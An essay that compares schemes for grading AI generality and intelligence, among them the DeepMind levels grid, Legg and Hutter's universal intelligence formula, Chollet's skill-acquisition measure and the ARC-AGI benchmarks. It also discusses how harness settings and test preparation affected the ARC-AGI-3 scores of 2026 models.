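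A calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic, so by the standard for depth it would be at Level 5, next to AlphaFold. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they don't count it as AI. Their reason can't be its performance, so it must be something about how a calculator works, which they wanted to leave out. Anyone using the grid therefore has to decide first, by some other means, which programs are intelligent at all.

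AlphaFold is at Level 5 because it predicts protein shapes better than the world's top scientists. Stockfish, a modern chess program that no human player can expect to beat, is also at Level 5. Deep Blue is at Level 4, perhaps because Kasparov still won one of the six games in their 1997 match.

Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate, and they don't always apply the percentiles strictly. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, although that level requires a system to match the top tenth of people who have the skill. They don't rate it Virtuoso because it sometimes draws hands with the wrong number of fingers. They also think it might be only Competent in practice, since most users find it hard to write prompts that produce its best results.

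As of September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. This made the chatbots Level 1 General AI, or "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level they think fits most earlier ideas of AGI.

The grid can settle some arguments about whether AGI already exists. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that it did, because language models could discuss and do so many things. Morris and colleagues classify their sense of AGI as Emerging AGI, and match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Virtuoso AGI. So someone who says AGI has arrived and someone who says it is far off may agree about what current systems can do, but use "AGI" to mean different rows of the grid.

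Later papers have repeated the 2023 rating. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) puts ChatGPT, Llama and Gemini at Level 1, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes that systems of about 2024 had reached only Emerging AGI. Both papers summarise the scheme rather than test newer models against its percentiles, and neither rating applies to a model released in September 2026.

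Placing Astra requires knowing whether it reaches the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. That requires a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues deliberately did not propose. Without an agreed list, two people could put Astra in different rows based on the same test results, and neither would be mistaken.

### A system with forty skills

Suppose a system does forty unrelated things at expert level, such as playing bridge, reading chest X-rays, forecasting frost and translating Finnish into Welsh, but can't learn a forty-first. Its makers can list everything it does, so it handles a clearly scoped set of tasks and seems to be narrow. By that reasoning, a system with forty thousand listed skills would be narrow too. Classifying it as general doesn't work either, because general systems have to be able to learn new skills.

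The columns, like the word "narrow", conflate the number of things a system can do with its ability to go beyond them.

Real systems have come close to the forty-skill case. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Commentators disagreed about whether to call it narrow or general.

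Among the grid's own examples, Morris and colleagues list language models as Emerging AGI and also, "for a subset of tasks", as Competent Narrow AI. This is a sensible way to describe a system that performs unevenly, but it means that a system's place in the grid depends on which tasks someone has picked.

### Adding steps between narrow and general

Zhang and colleagues insert a third column, "Broad", for what they call specialised generalists. These systems outperform 90 per cent of human experts in at least one field and do at least as well as an unskilled person at nearly everything else. They develop in stages, starting with expertise in one domain. Later they master about 20 per cent of everyday and work tasks, and match the median skilled adult across a broad range. At the last stage before Expert AGI, they handle about 90 per cent of tasks at the 90th percentile. In 2024 Zhang and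 colleagues thought some medical language models were close to the lowest stage.

The figure of 20 per cent comes from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that a fifth of the causes often produce four fifths of the effects. Zhang and colleagues infer that a system with 20 per cent of skills could handle nearly 80 per cent of typical situations. They don't show that the rule fits skills, though it does fit some things, such as the distribution of wealth in many countries.

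Their column is also only a limited improvement. All the stages before Expert AGI fall in a single cell, the Expert row of the Broad column, so a system that is expert in one field shares a cell with one that is expert in almost everything. The forty-skill system still has no place, because it can't do the other things an unskilled person can.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do better by grading breadth on its own scale. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and define five grades plus a null grade for systems that can't do anything. G.1 means mastery of one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones. G.2 means mastery of a family of similar tasks, such as board games. G.3 systems operate successfully in domains that require different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creativity. G.4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them.

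They place DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving cars at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, at G.3. They designed the scale for agents and paired it with separate scales for autonomy and other properties, but it is easy to extend to other systems. Deep Blue and AlphaFold belong at G.1. The calculator probably does too, because the grades don't depend on whether a system is intelligent. Astra belongs at G.3 or higher, and the forty-skill system, which previously had no place, belongs at G.3.

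That grade covers everything from systems that work in a handful of different domains to those that can do just under half of everything people do with their minds. The standard of performance also changes between grades, since a system has to "master" its task at G.1 but only "operate successfully" at G.3. AlphaGo earned its grade by beating the best Go players in the world. If ChatGPT-3.5 had needed to be that good at something, it might not have got a grade at all. A system's breadth depends on how well it has to do each task, which is why Morris and colleagues define breadth relative to a performance threshold.

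Writers who know both scales can still confuse breadth with depth. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compilation of criteria and tests for AI agents, reproduces both scales under the heading "Generality", but the five levels it takes from Morris and colleagues measure depth. A reader who took them for degrees of generality would conclude that AlphaFold, at Level 5, is among the most general systems, although it is among the least general on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

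A less formal proposal separates the ability to learn from the number of tasks. *The case for artificial expert intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong from when OpenAI's GPT-2 was current, suggests that between narrow and general AI there is a kind of system "capable of generalized learning in narrow fields of tasks". The writer disclaims any expertise in machine learning.

DeepMind's AlphaZero fits this description well. The same program learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, although DeepMind had to train it separately for each game. It would not have been useful for reading X-rays. Stockfish plays only chess, and the forty-skill system can do many things but can't learn new ones. The DeepMind grid puts AlphaZero and Stockfish in the same cell, and the forty-skill system would probably also fall in the narrow column.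 Separate scales for how many tasks a system can do and how readily it learns new ones would distinguish all three.

The term "artificial expert intelligence" has no settled meaning. *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues, 2024) uses it for systems that combine knowledge of a domain with the precise reasoning of top human experts. The paper begins with a question from the Talmud about whether a scholar with broad knowledge of many subjects is preferable to one with an exceptionally sharp grasp of a single subject.

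*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) drops the separate columns and has three levels, from "Embryonic" to "Ultimate" AGI. Ultimate AGI must be able to improve itself without human help. A system could presumably do every job that people do and still be unable to do this, so this scheme also combines breadth with a separate ability.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

All these schemes sort systems into categories. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Marcus Hutter argues that agents can be more or less intelligent, so it is more natural to measure intelligence than to define it by an arbitrary threshold. He and Shane Legg, who later co-authored the DeepMind grid, had proposed such a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure combines depth and breadth in a single number.

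Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed repeatedly, and a player guesses each time how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and the reward is the money the player keeps after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, but an intelligent player who noticed that the coins were biased would change strategy. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, test or problem can be written in this form.

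The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1, so it measures depth. The sum provides breadth because it covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has a large K because the program usually has to contain the whole string.

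Each extra bit in the description halves an environment's weight. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, people consider 10 the intelligent answer. A more complicated formula, 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48, also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. The weights likewise favour agents that expect simple patterns.

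If there were only three environments, with K equal to 2, 4 and 6, their weights would be 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64.

| Agent | Value at K = 2 | Value at K = 4 | Value at K = 6 | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.164 |
| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

The generalist scores ten times as much as the agent that is perfect in the most complex environment, as one would hope from a measure of general intelligence. But the agent that is perfect in the simplest environment and useless everywhere else scores higher than both. To match it, the generalist would have to raise its value from 0.5 to about 0.76 in all three environments. The formula therefore favours success in simple environments rather than breadth as such, and an agent gains from breadth only when the environments it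 adds carry enough weight.

The example is unfair to Legg and Hutter in one respect: it has only one environment of each length, but there are many more long programs than short ones. Suppose there were one environment with K = 2, four with K = 4 and sixteen with K = 6. Each group would then have a total weight of 1/4. The generalist would score 0.375, and the specialist in the simplest environment would stay at 0.25. The generalist would now win, although neither agent's abilities have changed, because there are more of the environments that only it can handle.

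The formula gives more weight to simpler environments, which aren't necessarily easier. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It would have a tiny weight, even though an agent could succeed in it by doing nothing. They chose to weight by complexity because Occam's razor is about how complicated an explanation is, not how hard it is to do well.

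Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's score would be "very low". It plays chess extremely well, but chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue does badly elsewhere. They compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it has seen, what it did and what reward followed. This learner picks the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It would probably lose every game of chess, but they rank it above Deep Blue because it would take advantage of simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

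They regard this as the right result for a measure of general intelligence, because Deep Blue can't adapt even to a change in the rules of chess. The ranking is harder to accept as a measure of every kind of intelligence, because Deep Blue gets almost no credit for what made it interesting. A research group that used Υ to track progress would have had little reason to build Deep Blue or AlphaFold.

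### Why nobody can compute the score

Nobody can calculate Υ for Astra or any other real system, because no procedure can compute K in general. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output would require running all the shorter programs to see what they print. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which, so a program that is still running can't always be ruled out.

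Legg and Hutter accept this. They say their measure is a definition, not a test, and compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, since no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence is random either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the original can't be used directly on real agents and develops an approximation that can. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing K with a quantity proposed by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. This quantity also counts a program's running time, so the search can stop programs that take too long.

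Even if K is approximated, the length of a program still depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. However, each extra bit halves a weight, so ten bits can change it by a factor of about a thousand. On a machine with the rules of chess built in as a basic instruction, chess would have a very short description and Deep Blue would get a respectable score.

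*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes up Legg and Hutter's suggestion to choose the machine by a rule, such as taking the universal machine with the fewest internal states. This would prevent people from picking a machine to suit their favourite agent, but it wouldn't show that the resulting weights were right.

### Splitting and merging tasks

The grids and grades have a less technical version of the same problem. They measure breadth by the range of tasks a system can perform, but there is no natural unit for counting tasks.

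The percentage of tasks a system can do depends on how the list divides them. If the list is playing chess, writing essays, diagnosing patients and planning journeys, a chess program can do one task out of four, or 25 per cent. Splitting "playing chess" into openings, middlegames, endgames, speed chess and chess problems raises the same program's score to five out of eight, or 63 per cent. A critic of language models could similarly lower Astra's score by dividing whatever it does worst into a hundred tasks and leaving "writing" as one.

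People can honestly count the same system's tasks in different ways. A program that translates between any two of a hundred languages does one task, or 9,900 if each direction between each pair counts separately. Gato's 604 tasks include dozens of Atari games, each counted as a separate task. Counting them all as one task would give a smaller total for the same network.

Weighting the tasks can solve this problem, provided that splitting a task also splits its weight. If chess makes up 1 per cent of a list, its five parts share that 1 per cent and the chess program gains nothing from the split. The hours people spend on a task, or the wages they earn for it, could serve as these weights. OpenAI's definition suggests this approach because it refers to economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues object that some tasks that require intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no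 well-defined economic value.

Any set of weights involves a judgment about what matters. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of how people discuss AGI, includes the DeepMind grid among definitions that start with seemingly neutral goals, such as giving researchers a common language. It is hard to stay neutral when choosing tasks, because Morris and colleagues want a benchmark of tasks that people value for social, artistic and economic reasons, and people don't all value the same things. Weights at least make the judgment visible, whereas in a plain count it is hidden in how someone divided up the list.

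Morris and colleagues propose to handle the problem by letting testers keep adding tasks. To show that a system has not reached a given level of AGI, testers would only have to find tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. If a system passed the great majority of tasks, including the new ones, its remaining failures would probably be too unusual to matter in practice. Even if the list were padded with easy chess tasks, testers could still rule out a chess program by asking it to write an essay.

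This works better for rejecting a claim of generality than for confirming one. To confirm generality, someone must still count failures and decide how many are too many. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be very high but less than 100 per cent, but they do not name a figure.

It would also help to group tasks on which performance is correlated. If systems that are good at chess openings are nearly always good at endgames too, the two can count as one ability. Psychologists construct ability profiles for people in roughly this way. But the groups depend on which systems are compared, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

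O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* rejects counting abilities altogether, arguing that no number of narrow intelligences will ever add up to a general one because general intelligence depends on how abilities are integrated, not on how many there are. A tester could look for integration by setting tasks that need several abilities at once, such as reading a patient's letter in Welsh, working out a safe dose and writing a tactful reply. The argument is a good reason to be unimpressed by the forty-skill system if it can't combine its skills, but somebody still has to choose which combinations to test.

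If one system can do everything another can to the same standard, and other things as well, it is broader no matter how the tasks are divided up and counted. This rule can't rank every pair. For example, it can't place Astra above Deep Blue at the Virtuoso standard unless Astra plays chess as well as Deep Blue. A looser check is whether a verdict stays the same when the list of tasks changes. Deep Blue is narrow on any list that isn't filled with chess, and Astra is broad on any list that samples widely from the subjects people write about. Whether Astra matches the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks is much more likely to depend on which tasks are listed.

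Another weakness of a fixed list is that developers can train a system on whatever it contains. But they can't prepare a system for every use people might find for it, which is why Morris and colleagues think the ability to learn new skills is essential to generality. A system with thirty skills that can learn another in an afternoon will overtake the forty-skill system in less than two weeks.

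## Classifying systems by how efficiently they learn something new

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which a system with many skills can still lack. He considers a machine's skill at a task poor evidence of its intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they want by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough training data. Neither method makes the system better at anything they did not prepare it for.

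### How developers can buy skill

Deep Blue is Chollet's example of skill that came from built-in knowledge. To show that skill can also come from data, he describes a program that stores every situation it has met along with a good response. When it meets a new situation, it uses the response stored with the most similar one. This is Block's lookup table, except that the match doesn't have to be exact. With unlimited practice data, the program could master any video game, because every new situation would be close to a stored one. More data would never help it with a situation unlike any it had stored.

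Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. One of them, OpenAI Five, beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

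Chollet uses this to explain the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it through a general ability that they could also have used to learn other things. That inference fails when engineers build the skill into a machine. In his view, the intelligence was in the engineers' work, and the finished program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

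What matters to Chollet is generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. He distinguishes four grades of it:

| Grade | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | only cases that involve no uncertainty | a noughts-and-crosses program that checks every line of play |
| Local | new cases of a known task, after many similar examples | telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
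| Broad | situations its makers did not foresee, across a wide family of related tasks | a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | people |

The calculator shows no generalisation, because its rules already cover every sum. AlphaFold shows local generalisation, because it predicts the shapes of new proteins after training on many known ones. Deep Blue is harder to classify. It found good moves in positions its designers had never seen, which suggests local generalisation, but it did so without learning anything. In 2019 Chollet thought even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalisation.

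A situation can also be new to a system but familiar to its developers. If a teacher has seen an exam paper and prepared the class for it, the questions may still be new to the pupils, but their answers are weak evidence of how they would do on a different paper. Chollet therefore wants tests that are new to both the system and its developers, and calls success on them developer-aware generalisation.

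### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew already, how much experience it had and how much the tasks required it to adapt. In symbols, with the notation slightly simplified:

I = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω × θ × Σ<sub>C</sub> p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- T is a task, and Avg takes the average over a scope, which is the set of tasks that the rater has chosen. For human-like intelligence, these are tasks that matter to people.
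- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the rater puts on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice with its situations, responses and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula after which the system succeeds, so a system that learns a task half the time gets roughly half the credit.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that is still missing after combining what the system started with and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice.
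- P stands for priors, also from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that the system contained before it began to practise.
- E is experience. At each step of practice, Chollet counts the useful information that the system had not yet absorbed, then adds up the steps. E can be much greater than 1.

He measures information as Legg and Hutter do, by the length of the shortest program.

Generalisation difficulty is the least obvious term, and Chollet explains it with three points on a line. A learner is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on −0.1, which is also "true". A learner that had kept both examples and copied the answer of the nearer one would have got it right. Legg and Hutter built a preference for simple explanations into their measure, but Chollet points out that the simplest rule for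 past examples can discard information needed for future ones.

### A hundred games or ten million

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million. Suppose also that the shortest program that plays to this standard is 1,000 bits long, and that both systems start with 100 of those bits, so P is 0.1. Let GD be 0.3, let both systems always succeed eventually, and set the value terms to 1.

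The quick learner gets 9 useful bits from each game and absorbs them all. After a hundred games that makes 900 bits, so E is 0.9. The slow learner absorbs very little at a time, so the same information keeps counting as new to it. If each game offers it an average of 0.009 useful bits, ten million games offer 90,000, and E is 90. The table adds a third system whose makers built in the whole solution:

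| System | Practice games | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Slow learner | 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 90 | 0.3 | 0.0033 |
| Ready-made player | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three play equally well. The slow learner played 100,000 times as many games as the quick one, but the quick one scores only about 90 times as high because the formula counts useful information rather than games.

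The ready-made player has a denominator of only 1, the same as the quick learner's, but its GD is 0 because it started with a complete solution. In general, a system that starts with nine tenths of a solution can have a GD of at most 0.1. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers the score by reducing the numerator, whereas additional training data lowers it by increasing the denominator.

Deep Blue's chess skill was built in, so it scores zero at chess, as would a version that played twice as well. The weight given to chess makes no difference, unlike in Legg and Hutter's sum. The forty-skill system would also score zero on each of its skills.

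AlphaFold's classification depends on whether we rate the finished predictor or the procedure that trained it. The predictor is what Chollet calls a skill program, the product of learning, and he would look for intelligence in the process that produced it. DeepMind's training procedure turned examples into skill, so it would earn some score, but on only one of the many tasks in a human scope.

These verdicts are hard to accept as a full account of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. Chollet claims no more than that. He writes that many definitions may be valid, and that he wants one that gives researchers a useful direction. Nobody can compute his formula either, because it relies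 on the same shortest programs as Legg and Hutter's, so he proposed a test that people could run.

### Three versions of a test for novelty

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to move one shape until it touches another. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has at most three attempts to construct the second one exactly.

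The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, the understanding of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that people seem to be born with. They avoid words and symbols so that other knowledge won't help. Every task uses a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private. He reported that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation tasks without training.

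*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the later results. The best of 913 teams in a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks, using a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 contest the top score reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a model adjusts itself to the examples it is given before answering. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, made the advance that increasing the size of earlier language models had not produced. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

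ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules that have several steps or depend on what a symbol stands for. People take about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained participants to check that every one was solvable. The winners of the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent, and Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent in July 2026.

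ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player isn't told what the controls do or how to win. The opening level of each game is easy enough to work as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. Of the 110 private games, the foundation uses half, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models and keeps the rest for its contest.

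The score depends on how many actions a player takes, because each action is a unit of experience with the game. On each level, the foundation divides the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 per cent for that level and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Thinking between actions does not lower the score.

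The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but a typical person doesn't necessarily score 100. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so someone who takes 15 actions instead of 10 scores 44 per cent. OpenAI has estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but 48 per cent describes ordinary performance better than 100 does.

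When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The April revision of the foundation's paper gives the highest score as 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported 0.25 per cent for the same model in March, when the baseline was the second-best of ten players. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an essay in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, lists the scores that followed: 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 for Opus 4.8 and 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. He guessed that if the trend continued, models would max out the test by the end of the year. Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

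### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, both records. A harness is the software that feeds a model information during a test and carries out its actions.

The main difference was what information Astra could retain. With the Standard harness, a model has to rely on notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction.

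OpenAI had pressed for these settings before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

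Chollet accepted much of this complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less fair when each uses its own settings. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

The results at different levels of reasoning effort show how much memory mattered:

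| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with its reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, a comparison that spread widely and appeared on TNW's own site, because the scores come from different harnesses. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7 per cent.

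That warning is right, but TNW's headline goes too far. The adapter contains no strategies for the games. It only lets Astra keep what it has worked out from one move to the next, as a human player does. Hand-built harnesses are different. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the harness from Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, according to its developers.

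The Duke result also led the foundation to conclude that leading models can read the grids well enough, because Opus 4.6 could win once it had a strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines scores. Each conclusion could be true of different systems. Contest entries have to run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours, which rules out models like Opus 4.6.

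At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after machines could finish the games, and admits that they did not. However, the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if Astra played each of the 55 games once, while a human tester cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

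ARC Prize calls the result a step change but not AGI. Before any model did well, it had already written that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover a small part of that. Each game has a fixed format, rules that never vary by chance, and a definite way to win, whereas much of what people learn has none of these features. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several of the abilities that researchers have proposed.

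The result weakens one argument against AGI in the foundation's launch paper, that the latest models adapt only in areas where their training supplied a lot of knowledge. Either Astra can adapt well in other areas, or its training supplied a lot of knowledge relevant to ARC-AGI-3.

### Does pretraining count?

Astra had already been pretrained on a large part of the internet before it played its first ARC-AGI-3 game. In Chollet's formula, what it learned in pretraining counts as priors (P) if we measure from the finished model, or as experience (E) if we measure from the untrained network. The choice matters because P can't exceed 1, while E keeps growing if a network has to see the same useful fact many times. Astra could therefore look like a quick learner if pretraining counts as priors and a very slow one if it counts as experience.

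The same difficulty applies to people. The players tested at the foundation's centre had lived for decades, and many had presumably played video games, so it would be unfair to count Astra's reading but not their earlier experience. But the amounts are very different. Someone who read 250 words a minute, 16 hours a day, for 80 years would read about 7 billion words. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

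A word count would still be a poor measure of P or E, because Chollet counts only information that bears on the task. For example, a million recipes in Astra's training data would not count toward either one when the task is chess. He concedes that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, a condition that Astra and a person cannot meet.

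The ARC-AGI tests are designed to avoid this problem by making all knowledge beyond core knowledge useless. If they succeed, counting a model's actions is enough, however much text it was trained on. A more direct method would be to train two copies of a model, one with puzzle games in its training data and one without, and compare how many actions they need on new games. This would separate the effect of relevant priors from the ability to learn, but it would be extremely expensive for a model like Astra, and outsiders don't have the data.

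### Learning that disappears afterwards

Astra learned each game as it played. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. But playing did not change the underlying network. If ARC Prize started the same game again without the notes, Astra would have to rediscover the rules, whereas a person would remember at least some of them.

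Chollet's formula counts this as learning. For simplicity, he assumes that a system carries nothing over from one task to the next, though he says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning. This assumption is harmless for comparing how fast two systems learn a single game, but it leaves out most of what makes learning valuable to people, who learn to drive once and then drive for fifty years.

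An office assistant might master the filing system in twenty minutes every morning and forget it every night. That is fast learning, but over a year of 250 working days the assistant would spend more than 80 hours relearning the same thing and never get to the skills that depend on it. Similarly, the thirty-skill system in the previous section would overtake its rival only if it kept each new skill.

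Forgetting over a shorter period lowered Astra's score with the Standard harness. Better storage could also reduce how much it forgets between games. In another test, a harness called PRO-LONG let Astra run code, and it wrote small programs for each game, such as one to find a way through a maze and another to predict where guards would walk. If a harness saved those files for the next game, the combination of Astra and its files would have learned something that lasts. Somebody would still have to check that it could find the right file and recognise when an old rule no longer applied.

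ARC-AGI-3 can't test lasting learning because its designers deliberately made the games unlike one another. Such a test would need a long series of games with related rules. If a system needed fewer actions on the twentieth game than a fresh copy of the same system did, it would have kept something useful from the earlier games.

### Keeping a test novel

Models took about five years to make serious progress on the first version of ARC-AGI, less than a year and a half on the second, and about six months on the third. The shorter times could be due to models learning better, laboratories having learned to prepare for the test, or both.

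The foundation believes that preparation played a part in the first two. A laboratory can have a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model will have seen puzzles similar to the private tasks, even if none of those tasks has leaked. The foundation cites its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. Its testers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC uses for them. This suggests that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, though Google may not have included it on purpose, since the puzzles are widely available online.

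Training for a specific benchmark can give even a small model a high score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, small by current standards, which the company trained from scratch on ARC data in about four hours, including the time to generate its answers. By Cognizant's account, it solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but only 17 per cent in ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call it generally intelligent, yet in 2019 a score of 76 per cent would have looked like strong evidence of the ability that Chollet wanted to measure.

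To make preparation harder, ARC-AGI-3's designers kept most of the games private and made them deliberately different from the public ones. They also compared games in pairs, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. These precautions protect the particular games, but a laboratory can still train on invented games that call for the same habits, such as trying each control once and watching what moves.

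It is hard to say whether such training is cheating. A person who has played many puzzle games also gets better at unfamiliar ones, and that is a real skill. For Chollet's purposes, the test is whether the improvement extends to games unlike those in the training.

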